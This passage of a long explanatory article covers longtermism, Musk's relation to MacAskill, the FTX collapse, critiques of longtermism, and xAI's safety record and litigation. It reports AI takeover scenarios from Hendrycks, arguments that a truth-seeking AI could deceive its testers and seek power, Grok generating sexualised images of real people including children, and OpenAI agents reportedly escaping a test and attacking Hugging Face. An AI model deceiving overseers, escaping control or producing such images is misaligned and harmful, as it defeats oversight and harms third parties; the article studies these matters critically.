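Musk's remark about learning what questions to ask reflects a similar humility. If nobody yet knows what matters most, it makes sense to keep civilisation going until somebody does, and MacAskill recommends much the same. But Musk often speaks about particular decisions as if he knew how they would affect the far future. In 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump for president, saying civilisation was at a "fork in the road". The next year he told a crowd that a Wisconsin Supreme Court election might not seem likely to affect "the entire destiny of humanity, but I think it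 will".

Someone following MacAskill's advice about uncertainty would hesitate to make this claim about a state court election. Such an election has some influence on later politics, but after a few centuries its effects are about as hard to predict as those of a shopper holding up a queue. Musk and MacAskill agree that much about ethics is unknown, but they disagree about how to act on that uncertainty.

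### Poverty and giving

MacAskill told The New York Times that he wanted very rich people to spend their money on pandemic preparedness, AI safety, bednets and animal welfare instead of yachts. Bednets help people alive today, and he saw no conflict between paying for them and caring about the far future.

By 2022 Musk had given large sums, including $10 million for AI safety research and Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion, but he had not joined the effective altruism movement. Members of Giving What We Can promise to give at least a tenth of their income. The New York Times put Musk's fortune at $220 billion. A tenth of that would have been $22 billion, almost as much as the combined fortunes of the movement's largest backers, Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz and Tuna.

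The disagreement became much sharper in 2025, when Musk was cutting spending for the Trump administration. He boasted that he and his team had "spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper". USAID ran most American foreign aid. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, said that anyone "altruistic at all" would have paid more attention to the hundreds of millions of people affected.

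A strong longtermist might move money from malaria to AI safety because it would save more lives there. That argument works only if the money goes to something better. Musk defended his cuts mainly as savings on waste and fraud, and cutting aid does not by itself make future people safer.

### Concentrated power

MacAskill fears that values could become permanent, so he wants a world in which many societies can try different ways of living and nobody can impose one answer on everyone. Musk made a similar point in 2016, writing that no single company or person should control AI. He also worries about AI with the wrong values. In February 2025 he wrote that "the biggest existential danger to humanity" was having the "woke mind virus", his name for left-wing ideas about identity, programmed into AI. His reason was that a very powerful system might kill all humans to prevent anyone from misgendering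 someone.

Both men fear that someone will build bad values into AI, but MacAskill's remedy applies to everyone's values, including his own and Musk's. Musk objected to other companies' values, and in 2017 he had asked for initial control of OpenAI. That demand conflicts with *What We Owe the Future*, although his stated principle agrees with it.

In March 2022, MacAskill offered to help Sam Bankman-Fried join Musk in buying Twitter, which influences what hundreds of millions of people read. He may have thought that Bankman-Fried would be a good influence on the company, but the offer was not entirely consistent with What We Owe the Future, which gives reason to distrust plans that depend on an owner's good intentions.

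### How MacAskill responded

MacAskill replied to Musk's endorsement with a detailed thread about where they agreed and the many places where they did not. He had reason to be grateful. Musk had praised his book in front of 108 million people shortly before it came out, and could have become the movement's biggest donor.

MacAskill was blunter with Samuel. He said that the prospect of powerful people taking his ideas much further than he intended "terrifies me". He worried that people would hear of longtermism and think, "That's the Elon Musk worldview", and he answered, "no, no, no". Samuel distinguishes weak and strong longtermism from what she calls "galaxy-brain" longtermism, the view that people should take big risks to make the far future a utopia. MacAskill told her that this view was mistaken. She replied in her article that readers could easily reach it from his own claim that a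 good future civilisation should also be big.

MacAskill was still criticising Musk's approach three years later, but he was now objecting to what Musk was doing in government, where earlier he had listed disagreements about space. In an email that Deccan Herald quotes, he wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures". He said the best way to protect the future was to maintain the international cooperation that global risks require, not to dismantle the institutions that make it possible.

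Musk did not respond when the same newspaper asked him, for its profile, to comment on his connection with longtermism. In the 2025 remarks the profile quotes, he talks about existential danger, Mars and consciousness, but never mentions longtermism, effective altruism or MacAskill. He came closest to the movement's ideas when he told Rogan, in a comment about spending on migrants, that the "fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy", then added that empathy is good but people "need to think it through". Effective altruists also tell people to think empathy through, but they usually conclude that one should do more for distant strangers, while Musk was arguing for doing less.

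### Why Musk endorsed the book

Musk may simply have agreed with the book, having held similar views for years. In 2001 he gave $5,000 to the Mars Society, which campaigns for settling Mars, and he founded SpaceX the following year, when MacAskill was still at school. In 2017 he told a Tesla lawyer by email that he wanted a larger pay package so that he could put money towards "minimizing existential risk" by spending it on Mars. "This is kinda crazy, but it is true," he wrote. He was not writing for the public, as the email came out only through a lawsuit over the package.

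Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute received the $10 million for AI research, believes him, and told Deccan Herald that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good". Bostrom was more guarded and took no credit for Musk's outlook. He said his impression was that Musk does his own thinking and is "not a follower of any one particular school of thought". That fits the post, in which Musk wrote that the book matched a philosophy he already had.

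The same email can also support a less generous explanation. Musk was explaining why he should receive a pay package with a projected value of $55.8 billion, and saving humanity is a flattering reason for wanting it. Paris Marx argued in the New Statesman (2022) that it was no surprise that powerful people were taking up MacAskill's view. Musk also tends to see existential threats in matters where he already has a project or a quarrel, such as birth rates, regulation or a court election. He did not obviously give anything up because of the book. MacAskill told him publicly that they disagreed about settling space soon, and Musk kept planning for Mars.

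This explains his choice of language better than it explains the post. If Musk had wanted to use longtermism to defend his businesses, he could have invoked it often, but he preferred his own phrases about consciousness and forks in the road. He could also benefit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. He has spent twenty years building rockets to save civilisation, so he would naturally like a book about saving it, and he may like it partly because it makes him look good.

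Musk may also have given the matter very little thought. The post took a few seconds to write, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* reports that he sent it in the early hours of the morning. He did not say which parts of the book matched his views or which of its recommendations he accepted. However, he had known MacAskill for seven years and had shared Bostrom's paper that spring, so he had probably come across the book's main idea several times before.

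Musk most likely endorsed the book because he already agreed with that main idea, which would not have required him to read the book closely. He already believed that humanity's survival over very long periods matters enormously, and MacAskill's announcement contained little that Musk would have disputed. The two men were much further apart on questions the announcement left out, such as what to do about Mars, poverty and power. The endorsement also came too late to explain the founding of OpenAI. xAI, which Musk started in 2023, is the only AI company he helped to found after the endorsement.

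## The FTX collapse and the charge that longtermism serves the rich, 2022 to 2026

Less than three months after *What We Owe the Future* came out, FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried had been one of the biggest donors to longtermist causes, so critics of longtermism now had a scandal to point to, but most of their objections are older than the scandal and do not depend on it.

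### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, and advised him to try "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm, founded his own, Alameda Research, in 2017, and started FTX two years later. By January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, according to Exame's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

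MacAskill and other longtermists connected with Oxford advised the Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) lists some of the fund's commitments. The fund promised $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. It promised about $7 million more for fellowships, prizes and similar projects at organisations he had ties to.

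In November 2022, FTX's customers could not withdraw their money, because Bankman-Fried had secretly moved it to Alameda. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026.

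MacAskill and four other advisers resigned from the Future Fund the day before the bankruptcy filing. That week MacAskill wrote on Twitter that anyone at FTX who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He pointed to earlier passages, including one in his own book, that reject the idea that the ends justify the means.

Some effective altruists had worried about Bankman-Fried much earlier. Crary cites a report that members of one group debated his ethics in 2018. MacAskill still called him "my collaborator" in messages to Musk in 2022.

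### Whether the philosophy led to the fraud

The best evidence that it did comes from Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. Exame reports that in a 2022 interview he said he would bet the existence of the world on a coin toss if winning would do twice as much good as losing would do harm, and that he would keep playing. Suppose that, on these terms, each win makes the world three times as good. After ten tosses, the world has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing. It would then be 59,049 times as good as before, so its expected value is about 58 times what it was at the start. Someone who goes strictly by expected value should accept all ten tosses, which is the fanaticism that worried Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill.

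Earning to give can encourage the same attitude to money. A second billion dollars would hardly have changed how Bankman-Fried lived, but it could have paid for nearly as much charity as the first. An altruist therefore has less reason than an ordinary rich man to protect what he already has. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong but had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught" (*Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*, Crypto Valley Journal).

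But a donor who cares only about malaria could be just as willing to gamble, so this evidence counts more against a way of using expected value than against longtermism. Willingness to gamble also does not by itself lead anyone to lie to customers about where their money is.

MacAskill argues that Bankman-Fried misused the philosophy, and the texts support him. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do applies only when the best options violate no serious moral constraint, and stealing from customers plainly violates one. The results were also terrible by utilitarian standards, since FTX's customers lost $8 billion and Bankman-Fried's foundation had given away $140 million. Crary answers that even longtermists who reject extreme measures offer very few safeguards against them. She has a point, because a reader who has just read that 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake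 may give little weight to a footnote about constraints.

The philosophy may also have had little to do with the fraud. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments, and prosecutors said he used it to cover Alameda's losses. The investments and political gifts might have served some larger cause (he also put money into Anthropic), but the real estate is harder to explain that way. Traders have long used other people's money to hide losses without any philosophical motive. Tallinn and Moskovitz funded many of the same causes with fortunes they had made at Skype and Facebook.

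Bankman-Fried's account of his motives would not settle the question, because Kaplan found that he had repeatedly lied under oath. Effective altruism probably explains why he wanted such a large fortune and may have encouraged his taste for risk, but the fraud itself looks fairly ordinary.

### Crary on present injustice

Crary calls the suspicion of fraud among longtermism's donors "a sideshow". She objects to longtermist philanthropy even when everyone involved obeys the law.

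She argues that longtermists inherited a blind spot from effective altruism. Effective altruists usually compare individual programmes, such as medical or educational ones, by how much each improves people's well-being. A programme can do well on that test without changing the institutions that keep people poor, so the same suffering returns every year. Critics had been making this objection since at least 2015.

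Crary also thinks that nobody can recognise injustice from the detached point of view that utilitarians adopt. Two villages might lose the same number of homes to a flood, one through bad luck and the other because a government had driven its people off better land and onto a flood plain. The loss of well-being would be the same, but only someone who knew the second village's history could see that its people were owed compensation.

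In an essay that Crary cites, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer reply that effective altruists can evaluate social movements as well as medicines, using the methods of sociology and political theory. Crary says this fails because they would still be adding everything up from no particular point of view. That seems too strong, since anyone who wanted to know whether a campaign for land rights would succeed would have to study the history Crary has in mind, even if they later compared the result with bednets. But Crary is right that the comparison would leave out the difference between paying the villagers what they are owed and making them better off.

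Crary's main example is climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming, and Ord has written that 13 degrees would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds it callous to concentrate on whether humanity would survive when warming is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and racialised and Indigenous groups are suffering most. She also thinks that ranking climate change below AI is doubtful even by Ord's own standards. He says environmental damage could cause political instability, which would make other disasters more likely, and she asks why that should make it less urgent than AI.

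Longtermists could answer that they are only deciding where the next million dollars will do the most good, and that people were spending under $100 million a year on reducing the risk from AI. Longtermist views also differ widely in how much they would divert. Greaves and Tarsney's minimal version might need less than 2% of the world's income. Strong longtermism would take much more, because anyone who believes that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets should stop buying bednets. Crary says her argument applies to both the weak and strong views, but her charge of diversion is much more damaging to the strong one.

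*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, objects that he takes endless economic growth for granted when growth has already dangerously destabilised the climate and other natural systems. The reviewers are appalled by his main reason for leaving coal in the ground, that survivors of a collapse might need it for a second industrial revolution. His reason is odd, though environmentalists would welcome the policy. Longtermists don't have to share his enthusiasm for growth, since Greaves and Tarsney found the long-term case for it unconvincing. The reviewers believe that people have a deep responsibility to future generations, but they reject the idea that one should maximise value, because it leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

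### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticize longtermism as part of a family of ideas that, they argue, descends from eugenics and drives the race to build human-level AI. They call this family TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and the extropians were an early group of them. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself explosively, and cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space. The rationalists are a community, formed largely around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, whose members try to reason better about questions such as AI.

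Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, traces the connection with AI to Bostrom and others who wanted a future full of digital posthumans. They thought superintelligence was the best way to get there, but realised that it might kill everyone. In 2000 the technologist Bill Joy had proposed giving up whole fields of dangerous research, but that would have meant giving up the posthuman future too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore looked for a way to build superintelligence safely. Torres concludes that "aligned" AI, as the field traditionally understood it, means AI that brings about this utopia.

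Torres is partly right about this history, since Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters includes a world that permanently stops technological progress. But people who work on alignment today often use the word to mean only that an AI system should do what people intend, and someone can want that without any interest in posthumans. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe also covers the destruction of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not just the failure to reach a posthuman utopia.

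The critics have some damaging quotations to support the charge of eugenics. Beckstead argued in his dissertation that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an openly racist email he had written in the 1990s, and Crary considers the apology racist too.

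Bostrom's email is a reason to think badly of Bostrom, but longtermism doesn't imply anything in it. Beckstead's passage is a bigger problem for the theory. Anyone who ranks lives by their effects on the distant future has to ask which survivors will contribute most to it, and they may be people who are already rich. A longtermist can avoid this by holding that everyone has an equal claim to be rescued, but that principle doesn't follow from expected value.

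The historical link to eugenics matters less in itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped develop statistical correlation, and researchers do not reject correlation because of him. Letting adults take a drug to slow their ageing, as some transhumanists propose, is also quite different from letting the state decide who may have children.

Others object that the acronym "TESCREAL" runs together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The complaint seems fair. Torres applies the label to both Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, although Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build human-level AI and Yudkowsky has campaigned to stop such companies. In September 2026 Torres defended the term as just a name for the Silicon Valley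 worldview. Yudkowsky and Hassabis may well have drawn on the same ideas, but that doesn't explain why they want opposite things.

The claim that these ideas drive the race also needs evidence about why people founded the companies. In OpenAI's early emails, the founders wrote mostly about Google, DeepMind and salaries. Anthropic's founders had closer ties to effective altruism, but the reasons they gave for starting the company concerned the next few decades.

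### Billionaires and unelected power

In May 2022, before FTX collapsed, MacAskill estimated that donors had committed about $30 billion to effective altruism. A co-founder of 80,000 Hours had suggested $46 billion the summer before. Crary thinks longtermism attracts the rich because it lets them believe that their success has singled them out to save the world, without having to consider whether the way they got rich is part of the problem.

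This may help to explain why longtermism spread among the wealthy, but a flattering belief can still be true. MacAskill's advice is also not all flattering. He writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends donating to effective charities.

It is also unclear whether the fear of extinction serves the interests of AI companies, and Bristow and colleagues list this among the questions on which people in the field disagree. Talk of extinction can make a company's products sound powerful and its founders important. But it can also persuade governments to regulate AI companies, which no company would want if it were only seeking publicity.

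The objection about power holds even if every donor is sincere. Large foundations can shape public life without answering to the public, and because they pay little tax, they use money that voters could otherwise have directed. At the Future Fund, for example, a few unelected advisers helped choose which protections against extinction deserved money, and when their patron went bankrupt, charities faced the prospect of returning his donations. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) extends the complaint to AI companies, warning that some of the world's richest men may be "deciding the fate of humanity".

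Donors who buy bednets are unelected too, but one who chooses the wrong malaria charity mostly wastes her own money, whereas a company that makes a mistake with superintelligence could harm everyone. Longtermists can take this difference seriously without giving up their view. Shulman and Thornley, for example, would have governments spend on the distant future only what citizens are willing to pay for. A strong longtermist might find that limit hard to accept if voters offered $5 a year and she believed that trillions of lives depended on spending more.

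### Critics who doubt the danger and critics who accept it

Critics of longtermism can disagree completely about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, many of whom study discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, protested that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm AI companies were already doing.

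Bristow and colleagues trace much of this quarrel to a disagreement about facts. Those who protested generally think the chance of AI escaping human control in the foreseeable future is negligible. If they are right, money spent on preventing it does little good, however much future generations matter. Longtermism then mainly explains why intelligent people worry about something so unlikely. Many safety researchers reply that their critics have no good argument for dismissing the danger, and some deny that one kind of work takes money from the other. Bristow and colleagues warn that both camps are partly stereotypes. Members of each support many of the same regulations.

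Critics who accept that AI is dangerous have to argue differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI. A few days later Talking Points Memo published *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, which described the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism as a mix of absurd ideas, but cautioned that this did not make AI "fine". People can hold bizarre beliefs about a danger and still be right that it exists. Jacobin also treats extinction as a real possibility and blames the men who are taking the risk.

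### Hendrycks on utilitarians and happy AIs

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 sponsored a statement on AI risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He has put the chance that an international AI arms race would end in catastrophe at 80%, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, and thinks such a catastrophe could kill most people or everyone. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians inside AI companies make the danger worse.

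Utilitarians count happiness equally, whoever feels it. If AI systems can be happy, and there could be vastly more of them than humans, the best future on this view might belong almost entirely to AI. The scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill use for the Milky Way include 10<sup>36</sup> future lives if they are biological and 10<sup>45</sup> if digital. A total utilitarian should give up a certainty of the first future for any chance better than one in a billion of the second, even if failure would mean no future lives at all.

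Hendrycks worries about what utilitarians at these companies would do if they could not have both guaranteed human survival and the greatest possible happiness, though he does not claim that they want humans to die out. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Some utilitarians think that AI systems with the right values would govern better, and they release systems capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk would not necessarily stop them, because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include happy machines that outlived humanity.

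Hendrycks's evidence that such people exist is suggestive but thin. Part of it comes from the estimates of one researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, who thinks that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than we are, and another 5% or so because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler and not with a democracy. Most of the rest concerns personal ties, such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky. Those ties show that people at Anthropic know effective altruists, but they aren't evidence that people there would risk human extinction to create happy machines.

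In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of the article among effective altruists, one reader objected that the movement is almost obsessively worried about extinction. A utilitarian might also want humans to stay in charge because she doubts that AI systems can be happy, or expects them to suffer. Another reader pointed out that anyone who wanted a universe of happy AIs would still have to solve the alignment problem, since a system with arbitrary goals would have no reason to make anyone happy. These replies explain why utilitarians and other people now want much the same safety research, but not what a utilitarian would do once she was confident that AI systems were happy and had good values, which is the situation Hendrycks fears.

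A longtermist doesn't have to be a utilitarian and can refuse the gamble in Hendrycks's example. Taking control away from people who have voted to keep it would violate the kind of constraint that Greaves and MacAskill respect in their argument. Someone could also care about the next billion years mainly because she wants humanity to live through them.

Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This gives humans a reason to put humanity first. One effective altruist objected that it might also excuse favouring one's own race or sex. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. He also suggests that once AI can do more of its own development, the US government may have good reason to block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. To do so, the government would have to decide which moral beliefs disqualify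 a person from building AI, and that power would be dangerous too.

In 2023 Hendrycks became safety adviser to Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with the companies he criticises. This is some reason for caution when he says that Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians. However, he had no financial stake in xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a page for a conference on AI, still listed him as an adviser in April 2025, with a salary of $1 and no equity. His centre is also hardly an ally of xAI. In June 2026 it appointed a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, as its president, according to Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). A week later Kim sued xAI, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*. Hendrycks was also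 criticising the movement that had largely paid for his work, since his centre had received over 90% of its money through Open Philanthropy in 2023, as VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* reported.

His argument also applies to Musk, because a galaxy full of conscious machines would satisfy Musk's wish to expand consciousness even if no humans were left.

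## xAI and Musk's conduct, 2023 to 2026

On 9 March 2023, Musk registered X.AI in Nevada with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. The registration papers became public in mid-April, and IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) pointed out the contrast with his call for a pause. In July he launched the company publicly as xAI.

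Musk did not strictly break the pause he had asked for. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter covered only the training of models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, not all AI research or existing products. A new company with no model of its own could spend six months hiring researchers and buying chips without violating the letter. The pause would also have helped such a company catch up, because OpenAI would not have been training larger models during that time.

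Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that Musk was among more than 1,100 signatories. Few readers could have known that he had just registered a competing AI company. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture were also running AI companies when they signed, but they did so openly. In 2026 Musk played down his part, saying he had been one of perhaps 500 people, but he had pledged the institute $10 million eight years before signing.

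Musk seems to have believed AI was dangerous when he founded xAI in 2023. In an interview with Tucker Carlson that April, he said AI could destroy civilisation and that the chance, however small one might think it, was "non-trivial".

### Curiosity as a safety plan

Musk's safety theory for xAI was that an AI built to seek truth and understand the universe would preserve humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He still held this view three years later, when he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that the most important thing for safety was that AI should be curious and "maximally truth-seeking", and that such an AI would "foster humanity". He said his "biological neural net" told him this, so it is more an intuition than a worked-out argument.

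Honesty would certainly help, because an AI that always reported its real plans could not do what Bostrom feared and pretend to be harmless until it was strong. But an AI that seeks the truth will not necessarily tell it. A spy finds out the truth while lying about who she is. An AI could likewise have accurate beliefs about everything, including the best way to deceive the people testing it.

The inference that a curious AI would care about people is even weaker. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to seek power, then curiosity does too. A machine whose main goal was to understand the universe would have reason to acquire energy, computers and instruments, and it might learn more from replacing a city with a particle accelerator than from observing the people who live there.

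A machine that found people fascinating might still not need eight billion of them, or treat them well. John James Audubon loved birds, but he shot them so that he could paint them. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose cancer research involves giving everyone tumours to test drugs.

Musk told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, for the same reason that chimpanzees are not in charge of us. His comparison also counts against him, because humans are very curious about chimpanzees and have studied them for decades, but in the same period have kept them in laboratories and cut down much of their forest.

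The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk of an old remark that people would at best become the machines' pet Labradors. He replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". They often are, but mainly because their owners are fond of them, and an owner who was merely curious about dogs might treat them very differently.

When Musk set out his theory about curiosity, he also said that developers should try to give AI good values and make it care about humanity. They would need to rely on curiosity only if they didn't know how to do that, and in that case they may find it just as hard to give a machine the right kind of curiosity. Thorstad's point that language models learn a good deal about morality from human writing is somewhat reassuring, but any decency they gained this way would not come from a love of truth.

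The theory fits Musk's wider philosophy that people should expand consciousness to understand the universe better. In both, he treats understanding as the main aim and seems to expect human welfare to follow from it.

### Grok's safety record

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also answers users and makes images on Musk's social network, X. Blasting News' *xAI* (2026), an Italian summary of press reports, says that xAI postponed a promised safety framework in May 2025 and that outside observers found the framework vague and incomplete. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, competitors that did publish system cards, called this reckless.

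The most serious public failure began in December 2025, when users found that Grok would make sexual images of real people, including children. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an estimate, cited by Virginia's attorney general, that Grok produced three million sexualised images in ten days. Around 23,000 of them depicted children, and nearly 30% of the images were still publicly accessible a week later. The European Union and Britain's regulator Ofcom opened investigations, California sent an order to stop, and India also issued an order.

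These images are evidence about whether xAI takes precautions, though they show little directly about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. O'Shei notes that developers already know how to filter requests and block the undressing of people in uploaded photographs. People have less reason to trust a company to take difficult precautions if it neglects easy ones like these.

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was buying xAI, which had itself bought X. At least 11 engineers and two co-founders said that week that they were leaving, according to *TechCrunch*, as cited by Liberal.gr. Some planned new ventures. Musk said the changes were meant to organise the company better. Two people who had left told *The Verge* that staff were increasingly frustrated by xAI's disregard for safety. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other claimed that Musk was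 trying to make Grok more unruly because he regarded safety as censorship.

Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI in June 2026, gives a different account of Musk. Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer* reports that Kim says Musk wanted rigorous safety testing but the co-founder Jimmy Ba kept refusing it. Kim says he warned that Grok might break discrimination laws or help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. His complaint also cites hateful posts in which Grok compared itself to Hitler, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). The companies had not commented when these reports appeared.

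Both accounts may be partly true. Musk could want tests for biological weapons and still dislike filters on what Grok says. Kim also has some reason to present himself as carrying out the chief executive's wishes. But Musk controlled xAI and had once been its only director. If he wanted rigorous testing and a subordinate refused it for months, Musk either did not know about the refusal or did not insist on the testing.

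xAI has also resisted some outside scrutiny. California requires AI companies to disclose what they train their models on, and xAI asked a court to block the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused and that the dispute had reached the appeals court. An objection to disclosing training data may simply protect trade secrets, though it sits awkwardly with a company devoted to truth.

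In xAI's favour, it took on Dan Hendrycks as a safety adviser in its first year, and in September 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher describes as safety improvements (*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Rivals have also had failures of a kind that worries longtermists more. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised forum, and some 700 joined the attack, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk : les IA les plus avancées* (2026).

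States were still filing lawsuits over xAI at the end of the year. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, alleging that it knowingly failed to block sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, while advertising strong protections. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company ignored warnings from its staff. No court had yet ruled on these allegations.

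### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, when xAI was already competing with it. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by using his early donations to build a nonprofit and then turning it into a business that could make them rich. The Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that Musk sought more than $100 billion in damages, while The Free Press Journal puts the figure at $150 billion. Any damages would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

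The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert witness about the risk that AI would cause human extinction, and one of them, Steven Molo, told the judge, "We all could die." She limited what the expert could discuss and said it was "ironic" that Musk, despite these risks, was creating a company "in the exact space", as The Indian Express reported. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* reports that the judge said, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," when Musk kept mentioning the *Terminator* films.

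Her ruling made legal sense because the jury had to decide about donations and deadlines, and a forecast of human extinction would not have helped it. The ruling also meant that Musk's reasons for fearing AI were not tested under oath in any detail. Her remark about the irony of his position was not a finding that he was insincere.

Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked why xAI had used OpenAI's models in its training if Musk thought them dangerous. Musk answered that using other AI systems to check one's own was standard practice. When asked why xAI was not a charity, he said that "for profit companies can be socially beneficial", which is true but was also OpenAI's defence.

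The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring his claim about the charity and two to bring his claim of unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he did not realize until 2023 how far OpenAI had changed. He pointed to messages from late 2022, in which he called a planned $10 billion investment by Microsoft a "bait and switch" and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." OpenAI argued that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known years before, and Microsoft had been investing since 2019.

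On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable purpose. Savitt called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk insisted that the only open question was when the two men had stolen the charity, but the verdict supports neither statement.

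Musk said that day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times still described the appeal as planned. By then xAI had filed an appeal in the same court, but in a different case, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A judge had dismissed that case in June because xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

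### From a pause to enjoying the ride

For two years after founding xAI, Musk continued to give high estimates of the danger. In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI "going bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). He gave Senator Cruz a similar estimate the next year. In July 2025 he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would want to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

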